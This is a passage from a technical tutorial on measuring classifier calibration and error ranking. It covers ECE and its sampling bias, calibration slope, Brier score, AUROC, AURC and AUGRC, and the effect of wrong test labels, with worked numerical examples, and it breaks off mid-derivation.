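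Suppose a calibrated classifier with an accuracy near 0.8 labels 1,000 test items, and the evaluator uses 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 67 items, so σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 67) = 0.049, and the ECE will be about 0.04 by chance alone. In general, with n items, M equal-mass bins and an accuracy near a in every bin, chance contributes about

0.8 √(a(1 − a)M/n).

With 4,000 items the figure falls to 0.02, and with 200 it rises to 0.09. The figure is somewhat lower if the confidences vary, because accuracies close to 1 are less noisy. For classifier C from the first section, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.575, it would be 0.032.

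For the 100 predictions in the table, the same reasoning gives about 0.045, so more than half of the observed 0.075 could be due to chance. The strongest evidence of overconfidence is in the top bin. A calibrated classifier would make 1.5 errors there on average, and would make five or more about 2% of the time.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the effect with a model that predicts deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They used a smooth curve instead of bins, but their measure is otherwise equivalent to the ECE. The average error of the same type of model was 0.0130 when they tested it on 500 patients and 0.0044 on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 0.0120 on the smaller samples. The bias also makes comparisons between groups unfair, because a classifier tends to look worse calibrated on the group with fewer test items.

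Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that equal-mass bins reduce it. They recommend two alternatives to the standard ECE. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of chance's contribution in each bin. The sweep estimator adds equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. The debiased version did better for calibrated models and the sweep version for miscalibrated ones. Choosing among three repair methods by the standard ECE gave the best one for three of ten image classifiers, while choosing by the sweep version did so for seven. These experiments used the root mean square of the gaps, so the results may differ somewhat for the usual ECE, which averages absolute gaps.

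Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a correction called global inversion. It multiplies all the observed gaps by the same factor, between 0 and 1. The factor is chosen so that, if the true gaps were the reduced size, they and chance variation together would produce the observed average. If chance alone would produce an average at least that large, the corrected error is zero. For the three bins above, the method lowers the ECE from 0.075 to about 0.057. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, it removed 52% to 66% of the bias, depending on the type of curve. It sometimes overcorrected when the model was clearly miscalibrated.

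### Calibration slope

The calibration slope, a common measure in medical statistics, replaces the bins with a fitted line. The evaluator uses logistic regression to predict whether each answer is right from the log-odds of its confidence p̂:

log(P(right) / P(wrong)) = a + b log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)).

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means that the confidences are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. (Medical papers often define calibration-in-the-large as the value of a in a fit that holds b at 1.)

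If every prediction in the example has its bin's mean confidence, the fit gives b = 0.65 and a = −0.06. A confidence of 0.97 has log-odds of 3.48, which the formula turns into 0.65 × 3.48 − 0.06 = 2.20, or a probability of 0.90, matching the top bin's accuracy. With two labels, the log-odds of the confidence equal the gap between the logits, so a slope of 0.65 means the gaps are about 1.5 times as large as they should be. Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error.

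The slope method uses all the data to estimate two numbers, so it suits small test sets better than a diagram with many bins, but the 95% interval for the slope in the example still runs from about 0.24 to 1.06, which includes the ideal value of 1. The method also assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale. If a classifier is overconfident at 0.7 and 0.99 but underconfident at 0.9, the slope can still be near 1. The slope is undefined for a classifier with the same confidence on every sentence, such as classifier A.

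### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 100 predictions, it is 0.163. With more than two labels, the usual version adds up the squared differences for all the labels. That version gives twice the value when there are two labels, so published Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same definition.

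The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Calibration** is the weighted average of the squared gaps: 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.07² = 0.006.
- **Resolution** is the weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.77: 0.2 × 0.22² + 0.3 × 0.07² + 0.5 × 0.13² = 0.020.
- **Uncertainty** depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177.

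The total is 0.006 − 0.020 + 0.177 = 0.163. Resolution is subtracted because it is high when the classifier separates predictions that are likely to be right from those that are not. The total equals the score exactly only when all predictions in each bin have the same confidence.

Log loss is the cross-entropy from the first section, calculated on test data. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score, so its expected value is lowest when the classifier gives the true probabilities. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule that the calibration part of any proper score is the amount by which the best possible remapping of the probabilities would lower it. In the example, replacing each confidence with its bin's accuracy would lower the log loss from 0.519 to 0.483, so poor calibration accounts for 0.036.

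Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the squared difference does. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the total log loss, while no prediction can add more than 1 to the total of squared differences. Log loss therefore exposes rare, extreme mistakes better, but a few wrong test labels can dominate it.

The measures below are for the three classifiers from the first section, which all have an accuracy of 0.80. The ECE uses bins of width 0.1.

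| Classifier | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.80 on every sentence) | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B (0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong) | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.790 |
| C (0.95 or 0.575) | 0 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.392 |

The ECE does not distinguish A from C, but both proper scores are better for C, whose confidence carries some information about its errors. B has the worst scores even though it ranks its errors perfectly. A proper score alone does not show whether the problem is calibration or resolution, so it can supplement the diagram but not replace it.

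### Measures without bins

The ECE can jump after a tiny change in the probabilities. Suppose half the test sentences are complex and a classifier gives "complex" a probability of 0.5 for every sentence. Without bins, comparing each distinct probability with the outcomes gives an ECE of zero. If the classifier instead gives 0.499 to the simple sentences and 0.501 to the complex ones, the ECE rises to 0.499.

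*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes these jumps. At each point on the probability scale, it averages the differences between outcome and prediction, using a bell curve to give nearby predictions more weight. It then takes the absolute value of each local average and averages these values over the scale, giving more weight to regions with many predictions.

A wider bell curve never raises the result, so a user could lower the measured error just by smoothing more. To prevent this, the method uses the width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. The review also warns that another measure with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01.

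If the true value of smooth ECE is ε, some random adjustment of the probabilities, by no more than 2ε on average, would make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran provide software that draws a smooth reliability diagram with a band for sampling error. In their paper's first example, the smooth ECE is 0.138 and the ECE with 15 bins is 0.161. Smoothing does not fully remove the bias in small samples, because the method still takes absolute values of noisy averages.

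Berta and colleagues propose V-ECE, which deals with this bias differently. It divides the test set into five parts and uses four to estimate whether the classifier is over- or underconfident at each confidence level. On the fifth part, it adds up confidence minus outcome where the estimate indicates overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence where it indicates underconfidence. The process is repeated so that each part serves as the fifth once. For a calibrated classifier, these differences average zero, and getting the direction wrong can only lower the expected result. V-ECE therefore tends to underestimate the calibration error. It also reports over- and underconfidence separately.

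Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-label classifiers for tabular data. They generated new test labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. Most of the methods that find and measure the gaps on the same data overestimated the average absolute gap in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE was more accurate than smooth ECE, but not significantly more accurate than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and none classified text. With more than two labels, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate method tested.

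### Which calibration measures are sound

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses two standard requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is complete if its expected value falls to zero for every calibrated classifier as the test set grows, and sound if it stays above zero for every miscalibrated one. ECE with a fixed set of bins is not sound, because errors that cancel inside a bin still cancel with unlimited data. Lu and colleagues get both properties for a squared ECE with equal-mass bins by increasing the number of bins as the test set grows, but slowly enough that the number of predictions per bin also grows.

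A third requirement is truthfulness, which means that no other set of probabilities has a lower expected error than the true ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that the ECE is far from truthful. Suppose each item has a different true probability of being positive, between 1/3 and 2/3. A classifier that reports these probabilities exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 without bins, because the ECE then compares each prediction with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A classifier that answers 0.5 every time has an ECE close to zero. Bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. The paper also proves that, for all the earlier measures it considers, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the error. A developer who selects classifiers by their ECE may therefore choose less informative ones.

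The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the predictions at a random threshold q, adds up the differences between prediction r and outcome y on each side, and squares the two sums:

ATB = average over q of (1/T²) [(Σ_{r<q} (r − y))² + (Σ_{r≥q} (r − y))²],

where T is the number of predictions and q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. ATB is complete, sound and truthful. The crucial step is to leave out the usual division by the size of each bin. If the probabilities are correct and the outcomes are independent, the expected value is then the same wherever the boundary lies, so a classifier cannot gain by moving predictions from one bin to the other. For the 100 predictions above, ATB is 0.0049, while a calibrated classifier with the same confidences would average 0.0011.

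Truthfulness holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as "this sentence is complex". Lu and colleagues show that it can fail for confidence scores, because the classifier also chooses which label the confidence refers to. Their correction adds the error rate divided by the number of test items. In their experiments with image classifiers, the corrected measure and a classwise version ranked the classifiers in much the same order regardless of the number of bins.

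These truthful measures have limited practical value for comparing classifiers that are already close to calibrated. According to the theory in the same paper, their expected value for such classifiers is roughly a proper score divided by the number of test items. For the classwise version, that score is the Brier score, so ranking classifiers by Brier score would give nearly the same order. Lu and colleagues also caution that their ranking guarantees may not hold for badly miscalibrated classifiers.

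### Scores that are not probabilities

The ECE compares a score with an accuracy, so the score must estimate the chance that an answer is right. Most of the uncertainty scores in the previous section don't. The classifier's prediction for the sentence about ratification has an entropy of 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69. An evaluator could turn this into a "certainty" of 1 − 0.50/0.69 = 0.28, but the classifier's confidence is 0.80. The definition of entropy doesn't imply that answers with a certainty of 0.28 should be right 28% of the time.

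Suppose an evaluator sorts the predictions by uncertainty and assigns them evenly spaced scores from 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least. These scores always average 0.5. If the accuracy is 0.8, the signed gap (mean score minus accuracy) is −0.30, so the ECE must be at least 0.30, however good the ranking is.

In this case, a perfect ranking and a random one have the same ECE. A perfect ranking puts all the errors in the lowest fifth of the scores, where the average score is 0.1 and the accuracy is 0. The other scores average 0.6 and their accuracy is 1, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. With a random ranking, the accuracy is 0.8 at every score. The 80% of scores below 0.8 average 0.4, a gap of 0.4, and the other 20% average 0.9, a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

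Another flaw of rescaling by the largest value is that a single outlier can change the certainty of other sentences. If the largest Mahalanobis score in a test set is 36, a sentence with a score of 1 gets a certainty of 1 − 1/36 = 0.97. Adding one sentence with a score of 360 would raise this to 0.997 and change the test set's ECE, even though the classifier is the same.

A low ECE can be just as misleading. If a classifier's accuracy is 0.80 and its confidence score varies at random between 0.79 and 0.81, its ECE is close to zero, apart from sampling error. But the score is as useless for finding errors as classifier A's constant confidence.

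Evaluators should therefore not use the ECE to compare a distance, a variance or a rank with a softmax confidence. They can instead measure how well ranking predictions by each score separates errors from correct predictions. Or they can use labelled data to learn how often the classifier is right at each value of the score, convert the scores into probabilities, and measure calibration on separate test data. That result depends on both the score and the conversion.

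### What to report

A useful calibration report starts with the accuracy and the signed gap, which shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall and needs no bins. It also includes a reliability diagram with the number of predictions in each bin. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends also showing sharpness, which is how informative the predictions are apart from their calibration, because repair methods with similar calibration curves can differ in sharpness.

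Any reported ECE should come with the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and whether the calculation covers only the chosen label. Equal-mass bins are the better default. It also helps to report the ECE that a calibrated classifier would have by chance on the same number of items, and to repeat the calculation with a different number of bins. A proper score should accompany the ECE, since an uninformative classifier can have an ECE of zero.

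Bootstrap intervals show how much each measure depends on the particular test items. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, recalculates each measure, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If many sentences come from the same article, drawing whole articles is safer, because errors within an article may be related. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference.

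Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that folding also affects the ECE in every bootstrap sample, which shifts the interval upwards, and that the interval never includes zero, even if the classifier is calibrated. They suggest applying a correction such as global inversion within each sample, but they have not yet tested how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

For the 100 predictions, the main figures would be as follows. The intervals come from standard-error formulas, which a bootstrap should roughly match.

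| Measure | Value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Signed gap | 0.075 | −0.003 to 0.153 |
| Calibration slope | 0.65 | 0.24 to 1.06 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.112 to 0.215 |

The interval for the signed gap just includes zero, so 100 predictions are not quite enough to establish that this classifier is overconfident on average. With 1,000 predictions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.10. A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. Hanada and Futami show that the bias from wrong test labels generally remains.

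## How to measure whether uncertainty picks out the errors

Measures of error ranking use only how the predictions rank by uncertainty and whether each one is right, so they also work for uncertainty scores that aren't probabilities, such as distances and variances. Suppose a classifier with two labels makes ten predictions, and an evaluator sorts them from most to least certain. The 6th, 9th and 10th predictions are wrong.

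| Place | Confidence | Answer | Errors so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.93 | Wrong | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.91 | Right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.80 | Right | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.70 | Wrong | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

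### Comparing errors with correct predictions

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. If ten predictions are ranked from most to least certain and the errors are at places 6, 9 and 10, the three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. The errors at places 9 and 10 are each less certain than all seven correct predictions, so 14 pairs are in the right order. The error at place 6 is less certain than the correct predictions at places 1 to 5 but more certain than those at places 7 and 8, which adds five more. The AUROC is 19/21 = 0.905. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a tied pair counts as half.

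The AUROC's chance level is 0.5 however rare the errors are, which makes it easy to compare across datasets, but it doesn't show how much work it takes to find the errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 predictions are errors, and 98 of the 980 correct predictions have higher uncertainty scores than every error, while the other 882 have lower scores. The AUROC is then 882/980, or 0.90. But an editor who starts with the most uncertain sentence will check 98 correct predictions before reaching the first error.

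The AUROC is also imprecise when the test set contains few errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 errors among 1,000 predictions, and about 0.09 with 10 errors among 100.

### Precision and recall

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) reflects the editor's workload. With errors as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. The evaluator flags predictions one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the precision each time a flagged prediction is wrong.

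In the example, the first two predictions flagged are both errors, so the precision is 1 after each. The third error is the fifth prediction flagged, so the precision there is 3/5. The AUPRC is usually estimated by averaging these precisions, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.867.

If the order is random, any flagged group contains errors at about the same rate as the whole test set, so the baseline AUPRC is the error rate, here 0.30. With only ten predictions, random orders average 0.45, because an error ranked near the top by chance raises the score a lot. The average approaches the error rate as the test set grows. For the 1,000 predictions above, the AUPRC is only 0.09, against a baseline of 0.02.

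AUPRC values from different test sets are hard to compare because the baseline, which equals the error rate, varies. Khallaf and Sharoff report an AUPRC for softmax response of 0.31 in English and 0.37 in Russian, but their recall figures imply that about 11% of the English predictions and 16% of the Russian ones were wrong. The English AUPRC is therefore 2.9 times its baseline, compared with 2.3 times for Russian. The AUROC was also higher in English, at 0.70 compared with 0.65.

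### The risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, the classifier abstains on its most uncertain inputs and answers the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The last column of the table gives the risk–coverage curve. The risk is zero up to 50% coverage, rises to 0.167 at 60%, falls to 0.125 at 80%, and then rises to the overall error rate of 0.30 at full coverage.

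The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the column, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026):

AURC = (1/n) Σ_k (errors among the k most certain predictions) / k.

The ten values add up to 0.957, so the AURC is 0.096. A lower AURC is better. A perfect order would put the errors at places 8, 9 and 10, giving an AURC of (0.125 + 0.222 + 0.300)/10 = 0.065. A random order has an expected error rate of 0.30 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30.

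### How accuracy gets into the area

The AURC depends on how many errors there are as well as where they fall in the uncertainty ranking. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and has random uncertainty scores has an expected AURC of 0.05. That looks better than the 0.096 in the example, even though the scores carry no information about the classifier's errors. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that an AURC of 0.05 can be ideal for one classifier and no better than random for another. If every error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct prediction, the AURC on a large test set with error rate e is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is also about 0.05 when e is 0.30.

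One response is to subtract the area of the perfect ranking. The result, called the excess AURC or E-AURC, is 0.096 − 0.065 = 0.031 in the example. It is zero for every perfect ranking, but for other rankings it still depends on accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) shows this with two models that are right 20% and 80% of the time. If both rank their predictions at random, the formula above gives an E-AURC of 0.32 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

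Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess by its value for a random order. Their normalised AURC is (0.096 − 0.065)/(0.30 − 0.065) = 0.13, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. Other researchers use one minus this value. Here that is 0.87, so the score achieves 87% of the possible improvement over a random order.

Removing the effect of accuracy causes a different problem when comparing different classifiers. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC and AUPRC can encourage developers to make a model less accurate. Suppose the classifier in the example also gets the prediction at place 8 wrong. Its accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, but the new error is easy to detect because it is at the uncertain end of the list. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.905 to 0.958, the AUPRC from 0.867 to 0.950, and the normalised score from 0.87 to 0.94. The AURC gets worse,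 rising from 0.096 to 0.129, as it should when the goal is to choose a classifier.

A pure ranking measure works well for comparing several uncertainty scores for one classifier, because the predictions are the same. Comparing different classifiers also requires a measure that counts the extra errors one makes over another.

### The dispute over confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept that a summary measure should include accuracy but object to how the AURC combines it with ranking. An error near the top of the list raises the error rate at almost every coverage, especially where few predictions have been accepted. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the AURC as a reweighted risk. With ten predictions, an error at place 1 adds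 0.293 to the AURC, while an error at place 10 adds 0.010. Moving an error from place 1 to place 2 lowers the AURC by 0.1, nine times as much as moving one from place 9 to place 10.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. The area under that curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all thresholds. It has a simple formula:

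AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy. For the example, this is 0.095 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.065. (The match with the AURC of a perfect order is a coincidence.) A perfect order has an AUGRC of 0.045 and a random one 0.15. Moving an error by one place now changes the area by 0.01 wherever it happens.

Two other orders of the same ten predictions show how much the weighting matters.

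| Places of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 10 | 0.905 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.429 | 0.259 | 0.165 |
| Random, on average | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

When the errors are at places 1, 9 and 10, the AURC is worse than random because of the single confident mistake at place 1. When they are at places 4, 5 and 6, the AURC is better than random, even though most error–correct pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC and the AUGRC are better than random in the first case and worse in the second.

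Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in practice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. One method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors out of 446. The photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify the effect of bad test labels. In a benchmark of 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the datasets.

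Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps but kept E-AURC as their main measure. In their setting, a confident error passes without review, so they want it to carry extra weight. They also found that the two measures ranked their methods similarly (rank correlation 0.91). They acknowledge that E-AURC still depends on the error rate, and they report E-AURC together with the classifier's detection performance.

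Each position is reasonable for some uses. Errors at places 4, 5 and 6 are better than errors at places 1, 9 and 10 for someone who will accept only the top three predictions, which agrees with the AURC. But someone who will accept eight of the ten is better off with the second arrangement, which leaves one error instead of three. An average over all coverages depends on how these users are weighted. If the coverage is already known, the evaluator can report the error rate there instead.

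AUGRC and AUROC always rank uncertainty scores for the same classifier in the same order, because the classifier's accuracy is fixed and AUGRC is then a linear function of AUROC. The two results are therefore not independent evidence.

All these measures also treat errors as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same places in the confidence ranking have the same AURC even if one system's errors do far more damage, and that AURC can rank the less useful system higher.

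### Why most recalibration leaves these measures unchanged

A strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves the predictions in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC, the AUPRC or the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose an engineer applies temperature scaling to the example and divides the logits by 2. With two labels, this lowers the highest confidence from 0.99 to 0.91 and the lowest from 0.60 to 0.55. The average confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.76, much closer to the accuracy of 0.70. But the errors still rank 6th, 9th and 10th in confidence, so the AUROC is still 0.905.

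With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how texts rank by confidence, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, one text might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. Dividing the logits by 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.49, so the second text now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that reordering from temperature scaling has limited benefit. In their tests with three image networks, temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but hardly changed the E-AURC. Ensembles of five networks improved the E-AURC most, because averaging several models can reorder the predictions.

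A transformation that merges different values, such as histogram binning, can make the ranking worse. If binning merges the seven predictions above 0.9, the error at place 6 is tied with six correct predictions. The AUROC then drops from 0.905 to 0.810, and the AURC, averaged over all orders of the tied predictions, rises from 0.096 to 0.165. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this average so that the result does not depend on the order of the test file.

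### Measures at a fixed budget

Areas average over many coverages that nobody may use. If an editor can check 10% of the sentences, it is more direct to measure how much accuracy on the rest improves when the classifier abstains on the most uncertain 10%. In the example, this removes the error at place 10 and raises accuracy from 7/10 to 7/9, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. Abstaining on 20% raises it to 7/8, a gain of 17.5 points. Abstaining on randomly chosen sentences gives no gain on average.

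However good its uncertainty score is, a classifier with overall accuracy a cannot exceed an accuracy of min(1, a/c) at coverage c, a limit that Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use in *One Score, Two Decisions*. Eight small language models that they tested ranked the right diagnosis first for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even if a perfect score selected 10% of these cases, at most 46% of the selected answers would be right. In the ten-prediction example, the limit at 80% coverage is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, which the score reaches despite its misplaced error at place 6.

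Khallaf and Sharoff measured how much macro-F1 rises when a text classifier abstains on its least confident predictions. Macro-F1 is the average across labels of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Abstaining on the 10% of predictions with the lowest softmax confidence raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. In the detailed results for English, with softmax response as the score, the gains diminished as the classifier abstained on more predictions.

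| Share rejected | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Share of rejected predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 44% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 37% |
| 15% | 4.3 | 33% |

Even when only 5% of predictions were rejected, more than half of those rejected were correct, though their 44% error rate was about four times the overall rate. Rejecting 10% of predictions using Local Outlier Factor, whose AUROC was barely above chance on these texts, lowered macro-F1 by 0.3 points.

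F1 can fall even when abstention removes more errors than chance would. Suppose 10 of 100 apps are malicious, and a classifier detects eight of them, misses two and raises four false alarms. Its accuracy is 94% and its F1 for malware is 0.73. If it abstains on one false alarm and four correct detections, its accuracy rises to 94.7%, but its F1 falls to 0.62 because it has withheld half of its correct detections. Herzog and colleagues found that abstention lowered F1 for most of their classifiers. They also report the share of each month's errors that are among the 400 most uncertain apps. This measure avoids the problem with F1, but it doesn't show the harm from withholding correct detections.

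An evaluator can also fix the required accuracy and measure the coverage. Cattelan and Silva give an example with three image classifiers and a maximum error rate of 2%. One could answer 61.9% of the inputs and another 36.2%. The third could not meet the limit at any coverage, because its error rate never fell below 5%.

A result at one operating point may not hold at another. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can have a better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage and still be worse at 80%. Plotting the full curves shows where they cross. (The choice of a threshold for deployment belongs with the repair methods, since it needs separate labelled data.)

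Each measure answers a different question. The values below are for the ten predictions.

| Measure | Value | Random order | Perfect order | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.5 | 1 | How often is an error more uncertain than a correct prediction? |
| AUPRC | 0.867 | About the error rate | 1 | How many of the predictions I check will be wrong? |
| AURC | 0.096 | 0.30 | 0.065 | What is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over coverages? |
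| Normalised AURC (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | How much of the possible improvement over a random order does the score achieve? |
| AUGRC | 0.065 | 0.15 | 0.045 | How often is a prediction both wrong and accepted, averaged over thresholds? |
| Accuracy gain at 10% abstention | 7.8 points | 0 | 7.8 points | What does this checking budget buy? |

### Common reporting errors

Papers often don't specify which class is positive, but readers need to know this to interpret the scores. If we treat correct predictions as the positive class and rank all predictions by confidence, the AUROC in the example is still 0.905. But the AUPRC rises from 0.867, with a baseline of 0.30, to 0.96, with a baseline of 0.70, although the ranking is the same. Khallaf and Sharoff use correct predictions as the positive class for the AUROC and errors for the AUPRC. In experiments on recognizing unfamiliar inputs,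 *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) treats the familiar inputs as positive.

The direction of the score also matters. Passing confidence to a program that takes uncertainty as input turns an AUROC of 0.905 into 0.095. Direction errors are harder to notice in the area under a curve, because both risk–coverage curves (lower is better) and accuracy–coverage curves (higher is better) are in use. Khallaf and Sharoff label their risk–coverage area "lower is better" but report 0.92 for softmax response in English, where the classifier was right about 89% of the time. An average error rate of 92% is not plausible for a score with an AUROC of 0.70, so the number is probably an average accuracy. If so, higher is better and the comparison between methods on this measure has to be reversed. Papers also report normalised areas in both directions, so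 0.13 and 0.87 can describe the same result.

Some values cannot be compared across datasets because they are not normalised. In the 2023 experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the raw areas range from 8.55 to 6,299 across eight datasets because they are sums that grow with the size of the test set. Readers can use them to compare uncertainty scores for one model on one dataset, but not to tell whether uncertainty works better for toxic comments than for product reviews. Dividing by the number of test items would put all the values between 0 and 1, but they would still depend on the model's accuracy.

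Studies can also compute the area over different ranges of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier study and found that the earlier study had reported the same area, 0.311, for two scores that should have had different ones. This is probably because the calculation stopped at a coverage of 73.7%, where both scores led to the same answers being accepted. In the ten-prediction example, stopping at 70% would cut the AURC from 0.096 to 0.044 without changing the score.

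## What to do when the test labels are wrong or disputed

The measures in the last two sections compare each prediction with a recorded label. Wrong labels bias the results, but an evaluator who knows how common they are can remove much of the bias. Disputed texts may have no correct label, so the evaluator has to decide what the classifier's confidence should match.

### How wrong labels make a calibrated classifier look overconfident

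Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on a share a of the test sentences, and a share e of the recorded labels are wrong, regardless of what the classifier predicts. A prediction agrees with the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed accuracy is

ã = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a classifier's true accuracy is 95% and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its observed accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence is 0.95, so it appears overconfident by 9 points. More test data doesn't help, because the observed accuracy settles closer to 86%.

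Wrong test labels can make a calibrated classifier look overconfident. If a fraction e of the labels in a binary test set are flipped at random, measured accuracy at confidence c falls below c by e(2c − 1). With 10% of labels flipped, this gap is 2 percentage points at a confidence of 0.60, 6 points at 0.80 and almost 10 points at 0.99. Real overconfidence can also produce a gap that grows with confidence, so a reliability diagram alone cannot distinguish it from label noise.

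Wrong labels distort error ranking even more. Of the 1,000 predictions in this example, 140 appear to be errors, made up of 45 of the 50 real errors and 95 correct predictions with wrong labels. About two thirds of the apparent errors are therefore correct predictions, which a good uncertainty score generally would not rank high. A true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.63. Comparisons between uncertainty scores for the same classifier still hold on average, because the wrong labels shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor.

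Solving the formula for the true accuracy gives

a = (ã − e) / (1 − 2e),

which turns 0.86 back into 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. The division also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test sentences, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.7 points if all labels are correct and 1.4 points after this correction, so the wrong labels cost as much precision as losing three quarters of the test set. The error rate is usually an estimate too. If an expert rechecks 200 random labels and finds 20 wrong, the uncertainty about e alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of 2.4 points.

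The correction assumes that wrong labels are unrelated to the classifier's own mistakes, and so make it look worse than it is. This assumption can easily fail for text. If the test labels came from the source of each sentence, like the training labels that Khallaf and Sharoff took from Wikipedia and Vikidia, many of the wrong ones would be plain Wikipedia sentences labelled "complex". A classifier trained on such labels may also call these sentences complex, and those answers would count as correct. Shared mistakes like these can make the classifier look better than it is. If the labels were wrong on exactly the sentences that the classifier gets wrong, its observed accuracy would be 100%.

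### More than two labels

With K labels, a wrong prediction agrees with a wrong recorded label only if both are the same wrong label. If all wrong labels are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/(K − 1), so the observed accuracy is

ã = (1 − e)a + (1 − a)e/(K − 1).

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, inverts this to get

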